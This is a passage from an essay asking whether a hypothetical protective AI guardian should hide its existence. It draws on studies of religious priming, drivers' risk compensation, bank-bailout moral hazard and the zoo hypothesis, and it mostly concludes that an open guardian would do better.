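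Will Gervais and colleagues then repeated the first two studies in the series, with 1,104 participants in all, in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* (2020). In the original studies, Kupor and colleagues had asked 61 people how likely they were to do 40 risky things, and 202 people how likely they were to take a recreational risk they were already considering. Both times, people who had unscrambled religious sentences said they were more likely to take risks. In the replications, people reminded of God were slightly more willing to take risks in one study and slightly less willing in the other, and both differences were small enough to be chance. Gervais and colleagues pooled the old and new results and calculated that the data were about eleven times more probable if the religious words had no effect than if they had one. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a replication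 database, lists another failed replication from 2023.

Kristin Laurin, who had worked on the original studies, then tried again with Cindel White and Chloe Dean. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*, they thought that both the original studies and the failed replications had relied on outdated reminders that don't work. In a new experiment with 631 American Christians, they asked some participants to think explicitly about God's influence over their lives. These people were more willing to take career, recreational and social risks, such as climbing a mountain or moving somewhere new for a job. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which on a bell curve means that someone who had thought about God would be more willing than someone who hadn't about 58 per cent of the time.

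This is the best evidence so far that belief in a protector makes people bolder. The experiment was large and preregistered, and the effect appeared for all three kinds of risk. But participants only said what they would be willing to do, and agreeing to a risk in a questionnaire is easier than taking it. White also points out that the result doesn't show whether religious people take more risks than non-religious people.

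### Passive people and bold people

A guardian might have more reason to worry about people who stop trying than about people who take risks such as climbing mountains. Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons reported in 2012 that people reminded of God put less effort into pursuing their goals but were better at resisting temptation. They proposed that this happens because people think of God as both controlling events and knowing everything they do. Their own effort may seem to matter less if God controls events, and giving in to temptation may seem worse if he knows about it.

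This result would help a defender of secrecy, since it would show that knowing of a single being makes people both more passive and better behaved. But several early results in this field have not held up, so this one needs the same kind of large replication before anyone relies on it.

It is also hard to reconcile with the later experiment on risk. A woman who moves to a new city for a job because she trusts God to look after her is not passive. White herself suggests that belief in God's protection may help people take opportunities they would otherwise avoid. Knowing they are protected could lead some people to attempt more and others less, depending on whether they expect the protector to rescue them when they fail or to do the work for them. If so, a guardian that rescued people but never did their work would be less likely to make them passive.

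### How far a reminder is from a revelation

Researchers assign people to the groups in these experiments at random, so believers in both groups should be about equally sure that God exists, but only one group has just been thinking about him. The experiments therefore measure what happens when God becomes more vivid to people whose confidence that he exists stays the same. Murray's argument depends on the same kind of vividness.

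The small effects don't refute Murray, because writing about God for five minutes is nothing like standing in front of him. A weak reminder can have little effect even if God's visible presence would have a large one. The effects don't support Murray much either, because his argument requires that people lose the ability to do wrong. Giving a stranger another 6 cents falls far short of that, and keeping the money isn't clearly wrong anyway.

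Religious participants in the comparison group who wrote about their homes presumably still believed in God, and most would have said that he could see what they did. They kept about 68 cents of every dollar, while those who had just written about God kept 62. This agrees with Schellenberg's point that firm believers still sin, and it suggests that people can believe in an all-seeing watcher without thinking about him much when deciding how much money to keep.

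These results don't show people's motives, which concern Kant more than their behaviour does. One person may leave five dollars out of kindness and another out of fear of God, but the experimenter records the same amount for both.

### An AI that everybody knows about

The lack of any effect on nonbelievers would not be very reassuring if an AI guardian announced itself, because almost everyone would believe in it. They could talk to it or watch it put out a forest fire. People would also know much more about what it does than believers know about what God does. A climber might be able to look up how many people it saved from falls last year, and if the number were high, she could rely on it much more heavily than most believers rely on God. The experiments on God may therefore greatly underestimate how much a known AI guardian would change people's behavior.

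But people also get used to things. A new guardian would be on everyone's mind for months, but after twenty years people might notice it about as much as they notice the fire service. The guardian could encourage this by rarely speaking and keeping its cameras out of sight. If being watched affects people mainly when they think about it, an unobtrusive guardian could leave their conduct mostly unchanged without hiding its existence.

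This works less well for protection. A shop assistant may go all day without thinking about whether the AI can see her, but a climber deciding whether to take a dangerous route has good reason to ask whether it would rescue her. So she will take the guardian into account however quiet it is.

Whether this makes her careless depends on what she expects. If the AI would catch her, choosing a harder route may be sensible. She is in danger if she expects a rescue that won't come, and the guardian can prevent that mistake by telling people where it doesn't rescue anyone. Believers have no such information from God, so the experiments can't show how people would behave if they had it. Evidence from people with real protection, such as drivers with seat belts, comes closer to this case.

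People would also blame a known guardian when it let something bad happen. Kupor and colleagues had people inflate a virtual balloon for money and rigged it to burst on the second pump. After it burst, people who had read about God beforehand felt more negatively towards him than people who hadn't. This result may not be reliable, since others from the same series failed to replicate, but it fits Dumsday's suggestion that God may hide from some people partly to prevent resentment.

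### The four questions

In this case, hiding is meant to protect conduct that doesn't depend on being watched, and the care and effort people put in when they think nobody will save them.

Staying hidden would probably help keep a guardian from changing how people behave, since thinking about God seems to change only people who believe in him, and nobody could rely on a guardian they had never heard of. But the measured effects of thinking about God are small, and the well-supported ones are slight increases in generosity and willingness to take risks, neither of which is obviously bad for people.

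An open guardian could avoid changing people's ordinary conduct by not drawing attention to itself. It could make people less careless by saying plainly what it won't do, but if it reliably rescues them, it can't stop them from counting on it.

This reason for staying unseen holds only if knowing that the guardian exists would change people a great deal, even when nothing reminds them of it. Researchers have not tested this with God, because they can only remind people of beliefs those people already hold. The guardian would also have to be reliable enough for people to plan around its help, which is more likely of a capable machine than of the God in these experiments.

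## Drivers who know that they are better protected

Unlike believers who count on God's protection, drivers can find out how many lives seat belts save. Economists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether safer cars make people drive less carefully. If they do, people who knew they had a guardian might also take more risks, which would offset some of its protection.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 description of it. Better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves only the same relative margin as before.

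### Why a safer car might go faster

The economist Sam Peltzman explained this as a trade-off between speed and safety. Drivers want to arrive sooner, and some enjoy speed, but driving faster is more dangerous. A padded dashboard makes a crash less deadly, so each extra mile an hour adds less to the driver's expected harm. Drivers therefore tend to speed up, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. This is rational, and a driver who trades only part of the added safety for speed ends up safer and still arrives sooner.

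Suppose that 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and that a new device would cut deaths by 30 per cent if everybody went on driving as before. It would save 300 people. If drivers offset a third of the gain by driving faster, 100 of those people die after all, and deaths fall by only 20 per cent. In general, if a device would cut deaths by a share *E*, and drivers offset a share *o* of the gain, the actual cut is

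*E* × (1 − *o*).

When *o* is 1, the device saves nobody, and when *o* is greater than 1, it costs lives.

Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how large *o* is. The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought that over time it would be close to 1. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. His supporters cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers were nervous, but within about a year accident rates had returned to their earlier level. However, Wilde didn't say how to measure the risk people are willing to accept. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah 2018) reports the objection that Wilde's theory can therefore explain any result. Whether accidents stay the same or fall, a supporter can say that the risk people are willing to accept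 has done the same.

### Peltzman's claim that drivers offset everything

In the 1960s the American government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Peltzman used earlier accident figures to project how many people would have died without the rules, and compared that projection with the actual deaths up to 1972. He concluded in 1975 that the rules had not lowered the death rate. Drivers had become safer, but more pedestrians were dying and more accidents were damaging property.

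The accuracy of such a projection depends on how well it accounts for other changes on the roads. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the figures to 1981 and allowed for factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found signs that drivers were endangering pedestrians and cyclists more, but the extra deaths were far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset.

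### Belts, helmets and cars that brake for themselves

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so a seat-belt law can affect them only by changing how people drive. Researchers therefore look for compensation in the deaths of people outside cars. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by about 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, who calculated these figures, were cautious about the cause. The law took effect everywhere in Britain at once, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

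American states passed their laws in different years, which allows a better comparison. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses figures for all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In the raw data, more belt use went with more deaths, even among pedestrians, possibly because people buckle up where roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws caused. These changes reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

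They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government expected 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of the gap, but careless drivers should also have hit more pedestrians.

Their result doesn't show that *o* is zero. Only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, against 35,000 inside them, so the figures for pedestrians are noisy. At the pessimistic end of the usual margin of error, extra deaths outside cars would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of the estimate, and about two fifths in the other. That is compatible with the offset of a third in the example above, but not with Peltzman's claim. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) later reproduced the original estimates and added 22 years of data. The stricter laws, which let police stop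 a driver just for not wearing a belt, were still associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths inside cars.

Some drivers clearly do compensate. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch experiment in which researchers asked people who never wore seat belts to put one on. With the belt on, these drivers drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. They would feel the greatest difference from wearing a belt, so the effect is probably smaller in people who have always worn one.

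Cyclists seem to compensate less. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make people ride more dangerously. Two supported the idea, three gave mixed results and 18 did not support it. In ten of the studies, people with helmets rode more safely, though this may only mean that careful people buy helmets.

A car that monitors the road and brakes when its driver doesn't offers the protection most like an AI guardian's. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied nine years of accidents in Texas, using the fact that carmakers added driver assistance to different versions of the same model in different years. Assistance reduced a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14 per cent, and of a fatal accident involving no other vehicle by about a third. Because these are real accidents, the figures already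 include any increase in risk from drivers paying less attention. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since a 2024 draft put the reduction in all accidents at more than half.

Drivers with assistance seem to use some of the added safety to drive faster. An American study followed 40 drivers for four weeks and found, according to Automotive Fleet, that they were 24 per cent more likely to speed on motorways when they used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, or a system that also helps to steer. The researchers calculated that speeding raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 per cent, but they did not know how far the system's quicker braking would offset this (Claims Journal, 2021). *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) compared models among 2.6 million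 Israeli cars and found about 12 per cent more speeding tickets for models with warning systems. The difference appeared only among drivers who were already prone to breaking traffic rules, and such drivers may also choose different cars.

So full offset looks wrong as a general rule. Partial offset occurs with some devices and some drivers, but there is no sign of it with others. People who know they are better protected usually end up safer, though sometimes by less than the engineers hoped.

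### Protection that people notice and can use

In a lecture published in *Injury Prevention* in 2000, James Hedlund asked when people "use up" added safety by taking more risks. According to Vrolix, Hedlund's answer depends on four things: whether people notice the safety measure, whether it affects them by making the task easier or making them feel safer, whether they have a motive to change what they do, and whether anyone controls them too tightly for them to change it.

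Brakes meet all four conditions, because a driver feels them at every stop and can turn them into a faster journey. A steering column that collapses in a crash gives no sign of its existence until then. This may be why several studies in Vrolix's review find more compensation for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that only reduce injuries. (The pattern has exceptions. Winston and Maheshri, two of the economists who later studied driver assistance in Texas, reported in 2006 that riskier driving seemed to cancel the benefit of airbags.)

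One experiment seems to challenge the condition that people must notice their protection. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and told them only about the eye tracker. The people in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task in which a helmet could not help them. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously made people think of safety. Researchers gave the same kind of explanation for the effects of hidden religious words, and many of those effects later disappeared in larger studies. Even if the helmet result holds, the participants could feel their helmets, but people protected by a concealed guardian would have no such cue.

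Hedlund's conditions rule out compensation for much of what a guardian might do, even if everybody knew about it. Someone who learns that an AI deflects asteroids cannot use that protection to travel faster or get anything else she wants. She may support spending less on telescopes, which would be sensible if the AI is reliable. But if the AI stops cars from crashing, she can rely on it to drive faster whenever she is late for work.

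### A safety record that gives the guardian away

Hiding may not prevent compensation in the second case, because drivers can adjust to a safer road without knowing why it is safer. They learn how late they can brake by braking late and not crashing. If a guardian secretly prevented most crashes, people would notice that crashes had become rare, and they might drive faster without wondering who was helping them. To keep them careful, the guardian would have to hide the added safety as well as itself, most easily by letting enough people die.

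Secrecy works better for disasters that are rare anyway. Nobody learns from experience how close they can come to nuclear war, because a world that has not had one looks much the same with a guardian as without. If governments knew that an AI would stop any nuclear missile, they might threaten each other more freely, and a government that no longer feared escalation might start a conventional war that it would otherwise have avoided. The people killed in that war would be like Peltzman's pedestrians, who are in more danger because better-protected drivers take more risks. A guardian that could prevent nuclear war but not conventional wars would therefore have a serious reason to keep its protection secret.

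### What would openness cost?

Vertlib and colleagues put deaths on the world's roads at about 1.3 million a year. A guardian that could prevent 30 per cent of these deaths would save 390,000 people a year if nobody drove differently. If drivers knew about it and offset a third of the gain, it would save 260,000. Openness would then lead to 130,000 more deaths a year than secrecy, and a defender of secrecy could fairly say that honesty comes nowhere near justifying them.

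The loss from openness could also be much smaller. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* describes a study of nearly 200,000 vehicles that followed drivers with different kinds of warning systems. The Brighter Side of News' *Advanced driving assistance systems can do more harm than good, study finds* reports that urgent warnings about leaving the lane or hitting the car in front led to riskier driving, which took away about 1.7 per cent of the safety benefit. At that rate, an open guardian would save about 6,600 fewer lives a year. Non-urgent alerts seemed to make people better drivers over time. A hidden guardian couldn't use such alerts, at least under its own name.

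The figure of 130,000 also assumes that a guardian could save as many people in secret as it could openly. With an offset of a third, secrecy saves more lives only if the hidden guardian can prevent more than two thirds of the deaths that an open one would prevent if people drove as before. Suppose an open guardian would prevent 60 per cent of road deaths if people drove as before, and therefore 40 per cent after the offset. If a hidden guardian could prevent only 30 per cent because it had to pass off every rescue as luck, 130,000 more people would die each year than with the open one.

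This seems the more likely situation, because an open guardian can do things that would reveal a hidden one. It could put automatic brakes in every car and tell drivers when they are following too closely. It could also stop cars from speeding past a school, so that better-protected drivers couldn't take more risks where other people would be harmed. On an empty road, it might let drivers give up some of their safety to save time, which is a waste only if the guardian cares about nothing except deaths.

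### The four questions

In this case, hiding is meant to protect safety itself, by keeping people as careful as they would be without a guardian.

It can do this for rare disasters, where people can't learn from experience how safe they are. It works badly for everyday dangers, because people respond to how often things go wrong, and a guardian that protects them well makes that happen less often whether or not they know about it.

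An open guardian would usually keep most, but not all, of the benefit. It could reduce the loss by warning people and restraining those who endanger others.

This reason justifies secrecy only if people who knew about the guardian's protection could exploit it and the guardian couldn't stop them. The guardian must also be nearly as good at saving lives in secret as in the open. An AI that could stop missiles but not armies might meet these conditions, but one that could do almost anything would not, because it could protect the pedestrians too.

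## Banks that expect rescue, and rescuers who will not promise it

A banker who makes reckless loans because she expects the government to save her bank is mostly risking other people's money. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. It differs from risk compensation, as when a driver speeds because she trusts her seat belt. The belt makes her injuries less severe, but she still risks her own life, whereas a rescue passes the bank's losses on to taxpayers.

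Moral hazard includes neglect. Verret (2021) quotes the economist John Cochrane, who complains that institutions able to borrow from a rescuer don't arrange backup credit or watch the quality of the assets they pledge for loans.

Central banks sometimes act as "lender of last resort", lending to a troubled bank when nobody else will, so that its failure doesn't bring down others. But central banks often refuse to say which banks they would save.

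### How rescue makes a bad loan attractive

Suppose a bank can make a safe loan that earns 5, or a risky one that earns 12 or loses 10 with equal chances. On average the risky loan is worth 1, so a sensible banker makes the safe one. Now let a rescuer cover the loss with probability *q*. The bank still earns 12 half the time, but it bears the loss only when no rescue comes, so the risky loan is worth

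½ × 12 − ½ × 10 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q*.

This reaches 5 when *q* is 80 per cent. Above that, the bank does better with the risky loan, which is worth 6 to it if rescue is certain. But the rescuer then pays out 5 on average, so the bank and the rescuer together gain only 1, compared with 5 from the safe loan.

Some hope of rescue does no harm here. With an even chance of rescue, the risky loan is worth 3.5 and the banker still prefers the safe one. So a rescuer could save many banks without tempting any of them, as long as no banker thinks her chance is above 80 per cent. (The threshold depends on the numbers. If the safe loan earned only 2, a 20 per cent chance of rescue would be enough to tempt her.)

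### German banks with and without a safety net

Moral hazard is hard to measure by comparing rescued banks with others, because only banks in trouble get rescued, and some of them just had bad luck. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, avoided this problem by using regional politics, which affected whether German banks got rescued but, they assumed, didn't affect how much risk the banks took.

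A working paper that preceded the article, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), describes the method. Dam and Koetter had records for all 3,517 German banks between 1995 and 2006. In an average year, about 8 per cent were in distress, and roughly three quarters of those received new capital from an insurance fund run by their banking association. The rest had to merge with other banks. Rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states that had recently rescued a large share of their troubled banks. Dam and Koetter used such differences to estimate each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble. They then tested whether banks that were more likely to be rescued got into trouble more often.

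In the published article, a two-standard-deviation increase in the expected chance of rescue raised a bank's probability of distress by about two fifths, from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. In the working paper, an increase of that size took the chance of rescue from 38 to 89 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption about regional differences. A state that had to save many banks last year may be a bad place to lend money. Dam and Koetter controlled for unemployment, growth and company bankruptcies in each state, which helps, but they could not control for every difference.

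The end of a government guarantee for German savings banks provided a cleaner test. Until 2001, the guarantee was so complete that the banks technically could not become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and after a lawsuit the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantee, with a transition period until 2005. No financial crisis had prompted the change, so researchers could be fairly sure they were seeing the effect of the guarantee rather than of a crisis.

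Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. They pointed out that, in theory, losing their public guarantee could have made the banks either more careful or less. It could have made them less careful because a guarantee lets a bank borrow cheaply, which makes its future profits more valuable and gives it more to lose by failing.

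The banks became more careful. They dropped their riskiest customers, and the average borrower's credit score, which Gropp and colleagues calculated from the firm's accounts, improved by 7.7 per cent. The average loan shrank by 17.5 per cent. Interest rates for the remaining borrowers rose by 0.88 percentage points, although another version of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* gives the rise as 0.46. The savings banks that had been lending to the riskiest firms changed the most. A comparison group of 877 other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, showed no such changes.

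So protection led these banks to take more risks, as it does with some drivers. Neither study shows that bankers became reckless, and most German banks with a good chance of rescue never needed it.

### Keeping the banks guessing

Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, describe a central bank as "in a box". It has to be willing to save banks in a crisis, because one failure could set off others, but this willingness encourages the risks that lead to crises. One way out is constructive ambiguity, a rescuer's deliberate refusal to say when it will rescue. In the example above, the central bank wants bankers to put *q* below 80 per cent while it stays free to save any bank it likes. The South China Morning Post article *A single-minded approach to ambiguity*, drawing on the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, compares this rescuer to a father whose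 spoiled children can never be sure he will step in.

The economist Xavier Freixas gave the policy a theoretical basis in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity* (1999). He weighed the social cost of a bank's failure against the cost of rescuing it, which includes the subsidy that expected rescues give to risky banks. If the rescuer can bind itself in advance and the failure would not be too damaging, its best policy is a mixed strategy. It sets a condition on how much the bank has borrowed from lenders without deposit insurance, then chooses at random which of the banks that meet the condition to save and which to close. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* also reaches a mixed strategy, on the grounds that nobody would believe a promise never to rescue and that a promise always to rescue would cause moral hazard.

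But a central bank with a mixed strategy can announce the odds of rescue without revealing which banks it will save. If it announced that it would save 70 per cent of failing banks, chosen at random, the risky loan in the example would be worth 4.5 and bankers would still make the safe loan. Freixas himself notes that the usual argument for silence, that banks would exploit an announced policy, doesn't fit the standard economic assumption of rational expectations. If bankers guess the odds correctly on average, keeping the odds secret doesn't make them expect fewer rescues.

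Bankers had something to base a guess on. Freixas cites a 1995 sample of 104 failing banks, of which the authorities rescued 73 and closed 31, which happens to be 70 per cent. Silence could still help if bankers guess too low, or if they dislike unknown odds so much that they act as though rescue were less likely than it is. This is possible, but it is a much weaker case for secrecy than the phrase "constructive ambiguity" suggests. (Nor do economists agree on what Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist who wrote the classic account of last-resort lending, would have thought of it. Freixas reads him as wanting the lender to announce its policy, whereas *Moral Hazard and Lending of Last Resort* counts him as a supporter of ambiguity.)

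### Why the guessing stops working

Goodfriend and Lacker argue that markets learn a central bank's real policy by watching what it does. To stay unpredictable, the central bank would have to spin something like a roulette wheel after each lending decision and obey the result, even when this meant refusing a loan it badly wanted to make. They think it would ignore the wheel, because it would still have the same reasons to save the bank after the spin.

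They contrast this with tax audits, which really are random. Tax authorities have learned that people cheat more if audits stop, and they carry out so many audits that no single one matters much. Bank rescues are rare, so each one makes bankers noticeably more confident that they will be rescued again. They then take more risk, which makes further rescues more likely.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened in the United States. Lacker (2024), in *From the "Lender of Last Resort" to "Too Big to Fail"*, writes that the scale and scope of the Federal Reserve's interventions in credit markets have grown significantly over 50 years. Seru (2025), in *How the Fed Became a Lender of Immediate Resort*, complains that the Fed's readiness to step in has left banks' incentives unchanged. Goodfriend and Lacker's argument predicts growing intervention, but finance also changed in many other ways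 over the same period.

Ambiguity also fails for the largest banks. Dam and Koetter observe that a regulator, whatever it said beforehand, will save a bank that is "too big to fail", and Freixas agrees that rescue is the best policy in such cases. Gropp and colleagues preferred to study small savings banks partly because a very large bank might lose its official guarantee and still have an unofficial one.

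### Rescuing banks and making someone pay

A rescuer can also reduce moral hazard openly by not letting the people responsible off completely. In the example, let rescue be certain but come with a penalty *f*. The risky loan is then worth

½ × 12 − ½ × *f* = 6 − ½*f*,

which is less than 5 if the penalty is more than 2. The bank's decision-makers need to bear only slightly more than a fifth of the loss for the safe loan to be the better choice. For anyone who cares only about averages, this has the same effect as a 20 per cent chance of bearing all of it. The rescuer can therefore save every bank, tell everyone that it will, and still not tempt them. Insurers use the same method when they make customers pay the first part of any claim.

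A bank that needs rescuing may have nothing left to pay with, so the penalty often has to fall on its managers or owners. The German evidence suggests this can work. In the working paper, Dam and Koetter found that official action against managers, such as limiting their powers or appointing someone to oversee the bank, weakened the effect of expected rescue and cut the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points. Fines cut it by 0.45 points, though that result is less certain. Warnings made no difference to moral hazard. With other measures of risk, the result for action against managers disappeared, while the result for fines mostly remained.

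Supervision has its own problems. Goodfriend and Lacker note that firms can move abroad or invent financial products that escape the rules, and that an authority that supervises a firm may seem to have accepted responsibility for saving it. In a model by Santos and Suarez (2013), requiring banks to hold ready cash led bankers to take more precautions at banks whose failure would threaten the system, but fewer at other banks.

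Goodfriend and Lacker conclude that a central bank can credibly limit its lending only by building a reputation for restraint. Calomiris (2016) is more hopeful about designing protection for banks. In *History as an antidote to misunderstandings about the lender of last resort*, he uses past cases to argue that powerful but limited protection can stabilize a banking system with very little moral hazard.

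### A rescuer nobody has heard of

A concealed guardian seems to avoid the central bank's problem altogether. Bankers who have never heard of it put *q* at zero, so they make the safe loan. The guardian can then save every bank that has bad luck without any banker counting on it. A public rescuer can't keep the actual chance of rescue at 100 per cent while bankers put it at zero.

The advantage is greatest for the worst disasters. Everyone who knew about a guardian built to prevent extinction would expect it to do so, just as the largest banks expect rescue because they are too big to fail, and the guardian could hardly keep them uncertain. Huang and Goodhart (1999) found in *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort* that a central bank mainly worried about failures spreading will be too eager to rescue, and that banks will take a lot of risk as a result. A guardian mainly focused on preventing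 catastrophe would be in a similar position.

If several governments were racing to engineer new viruses, each could save time by skimping on safety. If they knew an AI would contain any leak, they would have less reason to be careful than if they had never heard of the AI and had to consider what a leak could do. This is the strongest practical reason for a guardian to hide, because it applies to the dangers that matter most and doesn't depend on anyone loving or fearing the guardian.

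This reason for staying hidden assumes that rescue uses up resources or might fail. Rescuing banks costs taxpayers money, but an all-powerful protector could undo any disaster effortlessly, so it would hardly matter if people were careless. An AI's rescue could fail, because the AI might be busy elsewhere or notice a leak an hour too late.

### Ten lucky escapes

But people learn from outcomes as well as from announcements. Suppose the guardian secretly covers every loss on the risky loan, perhaps by steering a large order to the borrower just before it would have defaulted. The banker sees that risky loans either earn 12 or break even, and never lose money. She concludes that they earn 6 on average and makes more of them. She behaves just as she would if rescue were guaranteed, although she has never heard of the rescuer.

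People can't learn from repeated nuclear wars the way drivers learn from repeated braking. But near-disasters, such as false alarms and laboratory accidents, are more common than disasters, and people draw conclusions from how they end.

Suppose each near-disaster would end well half the time without a guardian and always with one. Each good ending then doubles the odds that there is a guardian, because it is twice as likely with one as without. Ten independent good endings multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who began by giving a guardian one chance in a thousand should now think it about as likely as not, while someone who began at one in a million should still put it at only about one in a thousand.

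Most people would never consider a guardian and would conclude that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Suppose a safety inspector starts with no idea how often such accidents end badly and treats every rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. Before the first accident, she should put the chance of a bad ending at one half, which happens to be correct. After ten good endings, the standard calculation puts the chance that the next accident ends badly at 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Her reasoning from what she saw is sound, but she now underestimates the danger by a factor of six.

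Either way people grow less careful. Those who suspect a guardian expect it to save them, and the others think there is less to be saved from. (If a bad ending would kill everyone, survivors could only ever remember good ones, and philosophers disagree about how much they should then infer from them. But most laboratory leaks and banking crises leave plenty of witnesses.)

A defender of secrecy could answer that people notice narrow escapes. If the guardian stepped in only at the last moment, an inspector would find that five of a laboratory's six safeguards had failed, and she ought to be alarmed even though the sixth worked. This would help for the first few accidents. But if the last safeguard works every time, she will come to trust it, and she may reasonably recommend spending less on the other five.

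The guardian could also let some accidents end badly. One would refute anybody who believed in a guardian that never fails, so the guardian could hide its existence by allowing fairly little harm. Hiding the effect of its rescues would require allowing much more. If one accident in ten ended badly, the same calculation would give the inspector a 1 in 6 chance that the next one would too, still only a third of the true figure. To give her an accurate picture, the guardian would have to let about half the accidents end badly, which means it would protect nobody.

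### Secret rescue or public limits

A known guardian could tell people what it had done after rescuing them. After containing a leak, it could publish which safeguards had failed and how many people would probably have died. The inspector would then learn that somebody had saved the laboratory and how dangerous it was. She might still be less careful than she would be with no guardian, but she would know what she was relying on and could prepare for the guardian breaking down or withdrawing. People with a hidden guardian would keep habits suited to a danger of 8 per cent while facing one of 50 per cent.

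It could also make rescue unpleasant for those responsible. A laboratory that needed saving might lose its licence, and its director might lose his job. A hidden guardian can't do this openly. It could secretly arrange bad luck for the director, but he would learn nothing from a punishment he couldn't connect with what he had done.

Announcing limits on rescue is harder. An AI might keep to them better than a central bank, because its makers could build it never to rescue a company from its debts, for example. It might even be able to decide at random whether to rescue and abide by the result. This seems acceptable when only money is lost. But a guardian that let people die because of a promise or a random draw would be sacrificing them to keep others careful, and nobody should want it to keep a promise to let humanity die out. For the worst dangers, an open guardian would have to rely on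 penalties and on closing unsafe laboratories before anything leaked.

Openness can do harm during a crisis. White and Walther, who study how regulators can make a failing bank's creditors share its losses, warn that intervention can reveal bad news that only the regulator had, which may lead creditors to pull their money out. A guardian that announced it was propping up a bank might start the run it was trying to prevent. This is a reason to keep a particular rescue quiet for a few weeks, until the bank is safe, which the guardian can do without hiding its own existence.

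Complete secrecy still has an advantage when a danger gives no warning, leaving no near-disasters to learn from, and no penalty could deter the people who cause it. One example might be a small group about to release a virus that its members expect to survive. But it would be strange for the guardian to hide from everyone else because of such a group, especially if it could stop them.

### The four questions

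Here hiding is meant to protect the care that people take when they expect to bear their own losses.

Staying hidden does stop people from counting on a rescuer. But every successful secret rescue also makes the danger look smaller, so people become less careful the more often the guardian has to act, and their care is what hiding was meant to protect.

An open guardian could preserve much of this care by penalizing the people responsible and reporting what would have happened if it had not stepped in. No one would believe a threat to let the worst disasters happen, so the guardian would need to supervise the most dangerous activities, which might restrict people more than they would like.

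The reason holds only for a guardian that can neither restrain reckless people nor make them pay, and whose rescues take substantial resources or might fail. The guardian must also be needed so rarely, or act so early, that the people it protects don't mistake its successes for evidence that they were never in much danger.

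## Extraterrestrials who watch and do not interfere

A guardian that never stepped in would not mislead people about how safe they are by secretly protecting them. Some astronomers think extraterrestrials may be watching us and deliberately leaving us alone in the same way. The idea is an answer to a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked at Los Alamos in 1950: "Where is everybody?" The galaxy seems old and large enough for other technological civilizations to have reached us long ago, yet nobody has found a sign of one.

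### John Ball's zoo

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that extraterrestrial civilizations know of us and deliberately avoid contact, having set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Ball thought that civilizations so far ahead of us would succeed in talking to us if they tried, so they must have decided not to. Many people had assumed instead that aliens were trying and that we hadn't managed to hear them yet.

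Ball admitted that the idea would be hard to test. If the aliens don't want us to find them and have the technology to prevent it, we never will. Felton (2023) quotes his conclusion that the idea is "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations". Even another thousand years of silence wouldn't prove it, because a message from the aliens could still refute it. Ball also found the idea "psychologically unpleasant", though he pointed out that other unpleasant hypotheses have turned out to be correct.

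Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, explained why the keepers might stay away. He quoted Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, who had argued that complete contact with a superior civilization, in which it gave us all its knowledge, would "abort" our further development. Ball preferred research, by which he meant discovering something "unknown to anyone else", to being a perpetual pupil. Staying away would also let the keepers study a culture they had not changed.

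Ball sorted the possible answers to Fermi's question into ten categories. His zoo hypothesis covers only two of them, in which aliens study us without "dabbling" in our affairs. He gave separate categories to aliens who do dabble, aliens who use Earth as a laboratory experiment, and an omnipotent God.

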